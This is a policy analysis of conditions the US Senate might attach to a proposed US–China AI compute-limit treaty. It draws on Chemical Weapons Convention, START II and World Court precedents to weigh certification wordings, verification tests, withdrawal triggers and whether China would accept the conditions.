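The chemical weapons reports contain a less clear example. In 2017 the State Department said it could not certify that Iran had met its obligations, partly because Iran had sent chemical weapons to Libya and had not fully declared its production sites. In November 2018, six months after Trump left the nuclear deal, the United States certified that Iran was in violation. The State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2022) gives the same two reasons among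 others, and dates the shipment to Libya to 1987. Part of each report is secret, so new intelligence may have justified the stronger finding, but the public evidence on those two points had not obviously changed.

The objection is right that a President can bend a certification, but that doesn't make certifications useless. They are easier to bend when they mix facts with judgements about the national interest, or use phrases like "to the satisfaction of the United States", which appears in Condition 29. Specifying a number of chips and a number of days gives the President less room to do this.

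It would also help if the intelligence director sent the agencies' estimate, including any disagreements among them, directly to the Senate Intelligence Committee, much as Condition 10 required in 1997. This is only a partial safeguard, because the director works for the President. But a President who signed a false certification would know that senators had the evidence against it.

### Wordings a President could and could not sign

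In his certifications of 25 April 1997, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997), Clinton did not certify that any rival was complying with the convention. Nearly all of the certifications concern American policy or the American reading of the convention. For instance, he certified that the United States would get warrants for certain inspections and would give some countries no help beyond medical antidotes and treatment. The main exception was the Australia Group's assurance about export controls, which came from friendly governments.

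The table applies that lesson to invented wordings for the compute-limit agreement. The judgements are projections.

| The President certifies that... | Could a President sign it? |
|---|---|
| the United States will treat any undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100s as a serious breach | Yes, at once |
| the agencies have told the Senate how likely they are to find hidden stocks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s | Yes, after a few months of work |
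| China has submitted its register and admitted the first inspectors | Yes, if both countries take these steps together before ratifying |
| the agencies have found no undeclared cluster in China | Perhaps, though it shows little if they are bad at finding them |
| the United States would probably detect 100,000 hidden H100s at a single site within a year | Perhaps, if the agencies agree that large sites are easy to find |
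| the United States has a 90 percent chance of detecting 10,000 hidden H100s within 90 days | Not now, but perhaps once inspectors can count chips reliably |
| China is not training any model above 10^24 FLOP | No, because a few dozen chips could do it |
| China fully complies with all its arms control agreements | No, because the United States has been unable to certify this for chemical weapons since 2021 |

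The President would probably do best to offer the second wording. It requires nothing of China, and it gives senators the facts they need to decide how much risk to accept. A senator who wanted more could ask for the third as well. Some would insist on the 90 percent test, which the President could offer to apply later, for example when the cap came up for review. Those senators might see that as a trick, since the United States would already be bound by then.

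The testing agreement would need much less verification, since hidden chips hardly matter to it. A President could certify that China had published its testing standards and named the officials who would answer the alert channel, but not that it had reported every serious incident. If China concealed one, the United States would be no worse informed than it is without an agreement.

### Tests of whether verification is good enough

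The intelligence agencies could use past cases to estimate roughly how long they take to detect data centers of different sizes. Many Chinese data centers that were once obscure are now public knowledge. Analysts could list those with more than 5,000 AI chips, find when each began operating, and check when the agencies first identified it. The estimated detection times would be too short, because most of these sites were not deliberately hidden and the list would leave out any that nobody has found.

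In a harder test, the United States could ask an ally to hide several clusters of different sizes on its territory, then give American analysts a year to find them using only the methods they could use in China. If the analysts quickly found most of the 5,000-chip sites, Scher and Thiergart would have been too pessimistic, and the 90 percent test might be achievable. If they missed the 50,000-chip sites as well, senators would have good reason to reject any compute limit that depended on searching for hidden sites.

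Chip counting needs to be tested separately. In a country with good records, such as Japan, inspectors could compare the number of chips companies bought with the number inspectors could find. An error well below 1 percent would suggest that counting could support a limit around 10^26 FLOP. If the error was 5 percent in a friendly country, it would probably be larger in China.

The speed at which a hidden programme might advance is the most uncertain number in the calculation. A laboratory could measure it by giving an isolated team 5,000 chips, the best public models and no new outside research for six months, then testing the team's progress on METR's tasks. The experiment would be expensive and might create a dangerous model, so the team would need strict security.

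## Deciding when the United States would withdraw

A President could honestly certify that the United States would probably detect cheating, and learn two years later that China had hidden 10,000 chips. Before voting, senators would want to know what would happen in that case. Many would probably ask for triggers, which are events named in the resolution of ratification that would prompt a decision about whether to leave the treaty.

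Withdrawal triggers could win over hesitant senators, because joining a treaty is less risky if the country can leave it. But a trigger that goes off too easily could end the treaty by mistake. The safest kind would probably require an investigation and a prompt vote rather than automatic withdrawal.

### Condition 13 of the 1997 resolution

The closest precedent is Condition 13 of the U.S. Senate's resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention. It applies when the President determines that there is "persuasive information" of a serious violation. That could mean that a member is keeping the capacity to produce chemical weapons, developing new agents, or breaking the convention in some other way that threatens American security. The President must then:

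1. consult the Senate and send it a report on the effects of the violation;
2. urgently seek a challenge inspection of the suspected sites;
3. seek or encourage a meeting with the other government at the highest diplomatic level;
4. impose any sanctions that American law requires and, if the violation is established, seek more from the UN Security Council;
5. consult the Senate about a resolution supporting continued membership, if the violation lasts more than a year after the President's determination.

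Condition 13 never requires the United States to withdraw. It also does not specify what happens if the Senate rejects the resolution of support or never votes on it.

The United States has stayed in the convention, although the State Department has certified Russian and Syrian violations since 2018. In a July statement to the OPCW, the United States (2025) called Russia's use of chemical munitions in Ukraine a clear violation. It is unclear whether any President has asked the Senate for the resolution of support.

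One reason may be that nothing happens until the President makes the determination. A yearly report that Russia is in violation is not formally a finding that Russia threatens American security, so the one-year period may never begin. In an AI treaty, senators could have the period begin when the intelligence director reports a probable violation. They would also want a much shorter period, perhaps 90 days, because a hidden AI programme could advance far in a year.

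### Automatic exit, a vote, or consultation

Senators could attach one of three consequences to a trigger. An automatic exit would require the President to give notice of withdrawal once the event occurred. A required vote would make the Senate decide by a deadline. A duty to consult, which is all Condition 13 imposes, would leave the decision with the President.

Automatic exit sounds toughest, but it would make the treaty fragile. Suppose American agencies examine ten suspicious Chinese sites a year and wrongly report a violation at 2 percent of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

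1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent

A Senate condition requiring the President to withdraw when a trigger is met might not be enforceable. In 1988 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, objected to a bill that would have required the President to terminate agreements with certain countries that supported terrorism. It argued that Congress could not place any conditions on the President's power to end treaties. The office cited this advice in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Negotiators could avoid the constitutional problem by writing the trigger into the treaty, but then China would have to agree to it.

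The effect of a required vote depends on what happens if the Senate does nothing. If the treaty ends unless the Senate passes a resolution of support, 41 senators could end a treaty that 67 had approved, because the Senate's ordinary rules would let them block the resolution by refusing to end debate. If the treaty continues unless the Senate votes to leave, 41 supporters could keep it in force by the same means, even after a proven violation. Senators could avoid both problems by guaranteeing a final vote by simple majority.

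### Extraordinary events and notice periods

Most modern arms control treaties already let a country withdraw, usually if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized" its "supreme interests". The country must explain the events and give some months' notice.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental treaties. The table includes several of these treaties and adds the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Finke lists the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.

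| Treaty | Duration | Reason needed to leave | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | None | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, ending the treaty |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now unlimited | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993, reversed it, then left in 2003 |
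| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Extraordinary events | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unlimited | None | 6 months | The United States left in 2020 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |

None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. They mostly cover cases where a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

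In practice, each government judges for itself whether events are extraordinary. Other countries can dispute that judgement, and many still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, but they could not make North Korea stay. The clause therefore does little to stop a determined government from leaving, though the notice period gives others time to react.

A notice period can also leave time for a bargain. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal just before it took effect, after talks with the United States. When the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo described the exit as a response to Russian violations, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). He said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance, in a statement quoted by the European Leadership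 Network (2020), but the United States left on schedule six months later.

The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty over Russian violations but stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention despite them. A likely reason is that it valued the two treaties differently. American officials said the Open Skies surveillance flights gave them no intelligence benefit. Leaving the chemical convention would have gained the United States little, since it had already chosen to give up the weapons. Whether an AI treaty survived a violation would probably also depend more on what each country still gained from it than on the wording of a withdrawal trigger.

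### Five years, then new conditions

Finke assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the compute used for training. He recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out when the parties could safely relax the cap. Its proposals would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the proposals after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

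The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on what to restrict. Finke would instead set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later, because AI advances too fast to leave it unrestricted during the research.

A fixed period could appeal to senators who would never accept a permanent limit. But Finke warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could prepare to expand the moment it did. A fixed cap would also loosen in effect as training became more efficient, without anyone voting to relax it. If training became three times more efficient each year, the estimate used earlier for hidden chips, a run at the cap in year five would achieve what takes about 240 times the cap today.

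Senators would probably want a vote on the new conditions. The 1997 rule that amendments must return to the Senate as new treaties would give them one, but it would also require 67 votes again within five years. A President could instead offer a simple majority vote on the two-year extension.

### Testing the four-month notice period

Finke would let a country withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. He considers a country outside the treaty that has been far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap, and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months, so four months' notice should give the treaty's members time to stay ahead.

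The calculation leaves out two delays. A member has to discover the building work before it can give notice, and it needs time to restart its own training afterwards. If both countries' training runs take equally long,

longest useful notice = construction time − time to discover it − time to restart

If construction takes four months and the United States needs two months to discover it and one to restart, the notice period could be no longer than one month. If construction takes 12 months, the notice period could be as long as nine. A four-month notice period is right for the fastest case only if the United States discovers the construction on the first day and can restart immediately.

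Finke also assumes a cap so high that reaching it takes about as much compute as one large American data center contributes to a leading model. The cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues is so low that the outside country could exceed it with chips in an existing building. Since the country would not have to build anything, no notice period would be short enough. But passing that cap would be a poor reason to leave, since dozens of existing models exceed it. The trigger for withdrawal should be a model that clearly beats the best ones the members have.

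Another drawback of a short notice period is that China could use it too. It could prepare quietly, give notice and resume large training runs four months later. The United States would therefore want a long notice period, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal took effect. Negotiators could deal with the two problems separately by requiring a year's notice to leave but letting the two governments raise the cap together within weeks if an outsider caught up. This would fail if the outsider were friendly to China and Beijing vetoed the increase, so senators might still insist on a faster way out for that case.

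If there were no serious outside rival, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause entirely. Senators would worry about this more than they should, because under the customary law of treaties, either side of a two-party treaty can end or suspend it if the other seriously breaches it, even without a withdrawal clause. Leaving the clause out would mainly prevent exits when the other side had done nothing wrong.

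### Four likely triggers

These are projections, based on the demands that senators made in 1997 and the worries they express about AI now.

The President would decide whether to certify a violation by China, using the intelligence agencies' estimate and the inspectors' findings. Satellites might show an undeclared building drawing 12 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, which could be a secret training site or an illegal bitcoin mine. Under a rule like Condition 13, inspectors would ask to go in, and a visit might settle the matter in days. Under automatic exit, the President would give notice and both countries would prepare to resume training, and they might not stop even if the building later turned out to be a bitcoin mine. The United States made a similar error in 2003, when it invaded Iraq largely because of weapons stockpiles that its own inspectors then failed to find.

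If China refused the visit, senators should treat that as a reason to vote sooner. Otherwise, Beijing could use the investigation to stall.

**A breakthrough outside the treaty.** The President would again decide, but much of the evidence could be public, because American testers could try any model that a foreign company released. A secret military model would be harder to judge. A false alarm might begin with a company that exaggerated its results, or that copied an American model and presented it as its own. Independent tests would expose most exaggeration within weeks, which would be soon enough unless the treaty required an earlier decision. Even a real breakthrough need not end the treaty, because the members could raise their own cap or press the other country to join.

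**A lapse in export controls.** Under the Senate's 1997 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a lapse in allies' chemical export controls would only have required the President to seek a Senate resolution of support. The same rule would suit chips. The evidence would be mostly public, such as licences, changes in allied law and shipping records. Even a Dutch decision to let ASML service one older machine could cause a false alarm. Automatic withdrawal would be a mistake, because controls could lapse without China doing anything wrong. It would also let an ally end the treaty by changing its own rules, and a President who wanted to leave could approve a large chip sale and then cite the lapse.

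If someone stole model weights from an inspected site, the company would usually notice first, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to work out who was responsible. An inspector might have taken the weights, but so might an employee or a hacker with no connection to the treaty. A company that disliked inspections would have a reason to blame the inspectors. If the President left the treaty on the company's word and an employee later confessed, it would be too late to undo the withdrawal. Leaving would not recover the weights either. A better first step would be to suspend inspections at that site while investigators examined the access logs, then change the inspection rules or expel those responsible. If the evidence showed that Beijing had ordered the theft, the Senate could vote on whether to stay in the treaty.

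### Presidents who leave on their own

Some senators, and probably the Chinese government, would have the opposite worry, that a later President could abandon the treaty for no good reason. The Constitution explains how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress and the President generally shared the decision in the nineteenth century. A President first ended part of a treaty alone in 1899, and this became the normal practice during the twentieth century.

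Courts have so far declined to stop presidents from withdrawing from treaties without Congress. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices considered the dispute a political question, and a fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the suit premature because Congress had not formally opposed the President.

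In January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that he did not consult the Senate, and they argue that a later President could probably rejoin using the Senate's original consent. That consent would help less if the United States mistakenly left a treaty with only China, because a two-party treaty ends when either country leaves. The two governments would have to agree to revive it, and the President might need another 67 Senate votes.

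In 2023 Congress tried to make leaving NATO harder by barring the President from withdrawing without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, also prohibits spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees. Marco Rubio, now Secretary of State, was one of its main sponsors in the Senate.

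An AI version might say:

> The President shall not withdraw from this treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress, unless the Director of National Intelligence has reported a serious violation and China has refused an inspection for 30 days.

This would make leaving the treaty easy for a stated reason and hard for any other. It could appeal both to senators who distrust China and to those who distrust the next President. Senators could put it in the resolution of ratification, but a separate law would be stronger because it could also block funding. A law would also have to pass the House, and it would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

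Nobody knows whether a President would have to obey a treaty condition or a statute that limits withdrawal. The Office of Legal Counsel claims that the President alone has the power to leave treaties. In 1979 it rejected a proposal to require the Senate's approval for ending SALT II, and argued that neither a condition nor a statute could impose such a rule. In 2020, on the Office's advice, Trump gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty without first giving Congress the 120 days' notice required by law. Congress took no formal action afterwards.

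A court might disagree with the office. Powell's opinion suggests that judges could decide the dispute if Congress had clearly prohibited withdrawal, and in 2012 the Supreme Court agreed to rule on a similar clash between a foreign affairs statute and the President. According to Lawfare, the NATO law's drafters wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position in court. But a plaintiff must show a specific injury to sue. An early version of the law would have helped by setting out how either chamber could authorise a suit, but negotiators removed that provision. Senators writing a similar law for an AI treaty should include it.

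The NATO law remains untested. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026), but he did not announce a withdrawal in an address where many expected him to. In September two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill that would end any move to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that the bill would also make the President explain the legal basis and expected consequences of withdrawing. Even a firm legal bar on withdrawal would only keep the United States formally in a treaty. A President who disliked an AI treaty could still stop enforcing the cap or turn inspectors away, and China would then have grounds to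 leave.

### Rehearsing a withdrawal

The Senate could compare withdrawal rules before choosing one by having former officials work through a dozen invented crises, some with real violations and some with false alarms, without knowing which were which. One group would have to leave the treaty whenever the trigger was met, another would hold a vote within 90 days, and a third would only consult. If the second group caught most of the violations and rarely left by mistake, senators would have a good case for a required vote. If it repeatedly stayed in the treaty while China pulled ahead, they would need a faster rule.

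The agencies' record would help determine how much evidence to require before withdrawing. Analysts could list past American accusations of treaty violations and count how many were later confirmed and how many were contradicted. An error rate of one in five would make any automatic trigger for withdrawal reckless.

The agencies could measure detection times for a certification, and those times would also help set the notice period. The courts would have to decide whether Congress can restrict withdrawal at all, and they may not do so until a President tries to leave NATO.

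## Whether China and other partners would accept the conditions

Withdrawal rules matter only if the treaty takes effect, which depends on China accepting it with the Senate's conditions attached. China could ignore a condition, attach a similar one of its own, bargain over it, or refuse the treaty because of it.

China would probably ignore conditions that bind only the American President, such as yearly reports. It would almost certainly refuse a two-country treaty that barred its inspectors. Its response to milder limits on inspection is harder to predict, because it could accept them and then apply the same limits to American inspectors. Other countries began to do this after Congress weakened chemical weapons inspections in 1998. In an AI treaty, such matching limits could leave both sides unable to check whether the other was obeying a compute limit.

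### The exemptions of 1998

The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress still had to pass a law applying it to American companies. The law passed in October 1998 with three exemptions for the United States:

- The President may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat" to national security, according to the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998). The convention gives members no such right, as the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (2003) pointed out.
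- Inspectors may not send samples to a laboratory abroad. This put the Senate's Condition 18 into a statute, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*.
- Plants handling certain chemicals in mixtures need to declare them only at concentrations of 80 percent or more. American officials had informally agreed with other governments on 30 percent.

Smithson (1999) reported in *Still Rudderless* that some Clinton officials called the right of refusal harmless because no President would use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, replied that it would then only encourage other countries to copy it. Joe Biden, then a senator, feared that a future violator would use the ban on foreign analysis to hide its weapons. The chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions.

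According to Smithson, two countries told the head of the inspectorate that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, wrote that India and Russia had begun taking steps to copy some of the exemptions. Both reports describe plans rather than laws in force.

There is more detailed evidence that countries copied American behaviour during inspections. American officials argued that inspectors should tag very few weapons for checking, and once refused to lend the inspectors an electrical adapter. Russia and South Korea later repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting tagging and sampling.

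The United States also declared its chemical plants three years late, so European plants received more than their share of inspections. Smithson lists China, France, Germany and Italy among the governments that threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until the United States complied. According to Tucker, European states did refuse further inspections in 1999.

Smithson and Tucker supported the convention and wanted the exemptions repealed or weakened, and Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews. The convention also survived the exemptions, and its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023. The exemptions did not prevent this because they mainly affect the search for undeclared weapons. Similar exemptions would do more harm to a compute limit, which would depend much more on finding what a country had not declared.

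### Russia's conditions on START II

The American and Russian presidents signed START II in January 1993. It would have cut each country's long-range nuclear warheads to 3,500 or fewer. The Senate consented in 1996, but Russia's lower house, the Duma, delayed its vote. According to the Arms Control Association, this was partly because members thought Russia had conceded too much. In 1997 the two governments agreed to a protocol giving both sides more time to make the cuts. They also signed agreements on which missile defences the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed.

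The Duma approved START II in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. Its ratification law, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* (2000), looks much like a Senate resolution of ratification. It requires yearly reports to parliament and stable funding for Russia's nuclear forces, and it lists events that would justify withdrawal, including an American exit from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Under Article 9, Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until the United States had ratified the 1997 protocol and the missile defence agreements.

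That made the treaty depend on a second Senate vote. Cirincione and Wolfsthal (2000) thought that the Senate was unlikely to approve any agreement that restricted missile defences, and that Russia would reject any agreement that didn't. Clinton never submitted the missile defence agreements. The United States left the 1972 treaty in June 2002, and Russia announced the next day that it was no longer bound by START II.

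The quarrel over missile defence might have ended START II anyway, since Russia could have withdrawn. But because of Article 9, the treaty never took effect, even though both legislatures had voted for it. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if the Senate required the President to keep chip export controls while China refused to ratify until the United States lifted them.

### The World Court reservation of 1926

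In January 1926 the Senate agreed that the United States could join the Permanent Court of International Justice, known as the World Court, with five reservations. Most were easy to accept, such as one requiring the United States to pay a fair share of the court's costs. The fifth would have stopped the court from considering, without U.S. consent, any request for an advisory opinion on a question in which the United States "has or claims an interest". The resolution, reprinted in *Senate Resolution No. 5* (U.S. Senate, 1926), barred the United States from signing until the court's members had accepted all five.

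The League of Nations invited the United States and the court's members to a conference in Geneva to discuss the Senate's reservations. Secretary of State Frank Kellogg declined. He wrote in a State Department letter (1926) that he had no authority to modify or even interpret the reservations, and that each of the 48 signatories should simply send its acceptance.

The conference met without him and made a counter-offer. According to its Final Act (1926), the delegates were willing to accept the first four reservations, but asked for a matching right to withdraw their acceptance of the special terms. On the fifth, they would give the United States only as much power to block a request as a member of the League's Council had, and nobody had settled whether a single member could block one. The Spectator objected that Washington was asking for a privileged position.

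Time's *national affairs and a speech* reported that President Calvin Coolidge said that November many members were unwilling to accept the Senate's terms, and that he would not ask the Senate to change them. Negotiators reached a compromise in 1929, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1935. The vote was 52 to 36, seven short of two thirds, according to a New York Times headline reproduced in Rare Newspapers' *U.S. refuses to join world court*.

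The court's members rejected only part of one reservation, because it gave the United States a privilege they did not have. China would probably object to an AI condition that gave the United States a right it denied to China. The Senate was responsible for the 1935 defeat, since the court's members had by then offered acceptable terms.

### What China wants

China's official statements on AI emphasize sovereignty and equal rights. The global action plan it published in July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among its principles. At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. These statements were aimed at developing countries as well as Washington, and they don't address whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centers. China's record with other inspections is better evidence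 on that question.

When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, it declared that members should not abuse challenge inspections to harm the security of others. Tucker lists China among six countries that later argued for exhausting consultations before any challenge inspection, although the convention doesn't require this. But China has accepted many routine inspections under the convention. It seems to tolerate inspections that apply to all members and to resist those that imply an accusation.

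China has also admitted American inspectors under pressure from Congress. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade China restricted its access, citing sovereignty and state secrets. After a 2020 law threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, China granted access in 2022. The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for about nine weeks, chose which audits to examine and saw complete working papers, although some personal data was for viewing only.

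That was a form of managed access, and it suggests that a Chinese refusal on grounds of sovereignty might not be final. The precedent is imperfect, though, because audit papers are less sensitive than model weights and refusing would clearly have harmed China. Senators considering an AI treaty would need to ask what China would lose by staying out.

China objects to American export controls on chips, but it also wants to stop depending on American chips. It raised its objection at the first official talks on AI in May 2024, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the disputes left unresolved in September. But Xi called for self-reliance in advanced chips in April 2025, and that September the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. China might therefore tolerate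 a guarantee that keeps the controls, particularly if it doesn't mention China. In its 1993 declaration, China called for an end to export controls inconsistent with the chemical convention, but it joined the convention even though the Australia Group kept its controls.

Equal treatment may be the hardest demand to meet. In August 2025 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called it "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger. China could make the same argument about chips and ask the United States to declare its stock first or accept more inspections. It might object less to an equal cap on training, since a cap below the level of existing models would erase much of the American lead in training, though the United States would still have more chips for running models.

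### Who decides in Beijing

In China, the State Council negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. In practice, Xi and the Communist Party's other top leaders would decide and the Standing Committee would follow, so China has no equivalent of a pivotal senator. Beijing would therefore find it harder than Washington to claim that its legislature limited what it could agree to, but the Standing Committee can still attach reservations whenever the leaders want them.

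Which ministry leads the talks could affect what China asks for. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in 2024, while the first session of the 2026 dialogue took place during trade consultations. Trade officials are more likely than diplomats to link AI to chips and tariffs. The military and security services would probably have the most influence on inspections, and they rarely explain their views publicly.

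It is also unclear who would carry out China's side of the testing agreement. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes China's counterpart to the American and British institutes as a network of existing organisations whose main job so far is to represent China abroad. A Senate condition requiring China to name a responsible agency would be useful and easy to meet.

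### Allies that supply equipment or host data centers

Two allies, the Netherlands and Japan, could block a treaty without joining it, because they would have to provide the assurances on chipmaking equipment described earlier. The Dutch object to controls that Washington imposes, but have adopted many of their own. In September 2024 they took over from the United States the licensing of two models of ASML machine. They would probably sign an assurance they had helped to write, as long as Dutch officials still decided what to license.

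Allies would also want protection from Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended those powers in November. An ally that promised the Senate that it would keep its controls for the life of a treaty would give China a reason to retaliate in a similar way. Negotiators could ask China to promise not to punish allies for such assurances.

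An American company could train a forbidden model in a large data center abroad unless the host country admitted inspectors. In 2025, for example, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Five European countries that hosted American missiles accepted Soviet inspections under a separate agreement that accompanied the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet medium-range missiles. Host governments would probably accept a similar arrangement for AI if it did not restrict their own companies more than American ones.

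Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be the most delicate case. A full count of chips has to start at the factories, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a party to the treaty. Nuclear inspections are a possible model. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognises Beijing but still inspects sites in Taiwan under an arrangement from the 1970s that includes the United States.

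### If China imposed the same conditions

One way to judge a condition is to swap the two countries' names and see whether the United States would accept the result. The table applies this test to the conditions senators seem most likely to propose for the compute-limit agreement. All entries are projections.

| Condition | Changes US duties? | China must act first? | Singles out China? | If China did the same | China's likely response |
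|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report on compliance | No | No | Usually | Beijing publishes its own accusations | Ignore or copy |
| Amendments return to the Senate | No | No | No | The Standing Committee votes on them too | Ignore |
| Guarantee that chip controls can stay | No | No | In effect | China keeps its controls on rare earths | Bargain |
| Samples stay in the inspected country | Yes | No | No | American inspectors must do all their analysis in China | Copy |
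| National security exclusion | Yes | No | No | China closes military data centers to inspectors | Copy |
| Criminal warrant for surprise searches | It could | No | No | A Chinese court or ministry approves each search | Copy |
| No Chinese inspectors | Yes | No | Yes | No American inspectors in China | Refuse if only two countries belong |
| China's chip register before deposit | No | Yes | Yes | Each country waits for the other | Refuse, unless both exchange registers |
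| 90 percent chance of detecting hidden chips | No | No, but it may need early access | Yes | China must be equally sure about American chips | Bargain over access |
| Automatic withdrawal after a violation | No | No | Probably | A false alarm on either side ends the treaty | Copy |
| Limits on the President's power to leave | No | No | No | Leaving becomes harder for China too | Welcome |

China and the United States would each find it easier to accept a guarantee that the treaty leaves their export laws unchanged than a promise never to relax them. In October 2025 China announced licensing rules for foreign products containing even small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended them for a year. If China made a permanent version of those rules its condition for ratifying, American manufacturers would protest.

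The detection test would be harder for China to pass than for the United States. In the earlier example, a 1 percent error in counting China's chips left 10,000 H100s unaccounted for. If American companies owned five times as many chips, the same percentage error would leave 50,000 unaccounted for. If China set the same condition, it would therefore need more intrusive inspections in the United States than the American condition would require in China.

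Automatic withdrawal would also become more dangerous if both countries adopted it. In the earlier example, American agencies had a 64 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in five years. If Chinese agencies checked as many sites and made mistakes as often, the chance would be

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent

### Inspector bans and local analysis

A ban on Chinese inspectors in the United States would lead to a ban on American inspectors in China. In a bilateral treaty, nobody would be left to inspect either country. The United States would probably lose more information than China would, because China is the less open country.

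A treaty with more members could still work if such bans were narrow. Suppose an international agency had 200 inspectors: 40 Americans, 40 Chinese, 60 from American allies and 60 from other countries. If the United States and China each barred only the other's citizens, 160 inspectors could still visit each country. But China might bar the allied inspectors too. Its sites would then be open only to the 40 Chinese inspectors, whom Americans would not trust, and the 60 from other countries. The treaty would depend on those 60 knowing enough about AI to catch a well-funded cheater.

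China could especially easily copy Condition 31, which the Senate struck in 1997, and use it against the United States. The condition would have barred inspectors from countries that had broken American nonproliferation law. China's version could bar inspectors from any country that had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, including the United States and many of its allies.

Refusing only some inspectors can also do damage. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several nuclear inspectors, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. A safer rule would let each country reject a small, fixed number of individual inspectors a year and require the inspection agency to replace them with people of similar experience.

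Keeping all samples in the inspected country is more workable, but only if the inspecting country can trust the equipment. In the chemical case, American officials suggested giving the inspectors a mobile laboratory. Smithson thought this would not help, because other governments would doubt an American analysis of an American sample, just as the United States would doubt a suspected cheater's own tests.

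The trusted cluster described earlier is a better solution because the inspecting country supplies the computers. China would install its own cluster in Texas, and the United States would install one in China. Senators who wanted this protection for American models would have to accept a sealed room of Chinese computers on American soil.

A disputed result would still be a problem. If the American cluster in China found that a stretch of training did not match the company's records, Beijing could blame a faulty computer. Chemical inspectors can send parts of a sample to more than one laboratory abroad, but under this condition the files could not leave China, so nobody outside could check. The condition should therefore let experts from a third country repeat the test on a second machine in the same building, and require the company to keep the hashed files until they finish.

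### Making the conditions easier to accept

Negotiators could discuss likely conditions with China before the Senate votes. Kellogg could not do this in 1926, because the Senate had already fixed its terms and left him no authority to bargain. In 1985 the Senate created a bipartisan group to observe arms control talks with the Soviet Union. A similar group for AI could tell American negotiators which of the senators' worries were serious, and learn from them which wording China would accept. But China would also find out what the pivotal senators needed, and might demand more in return.

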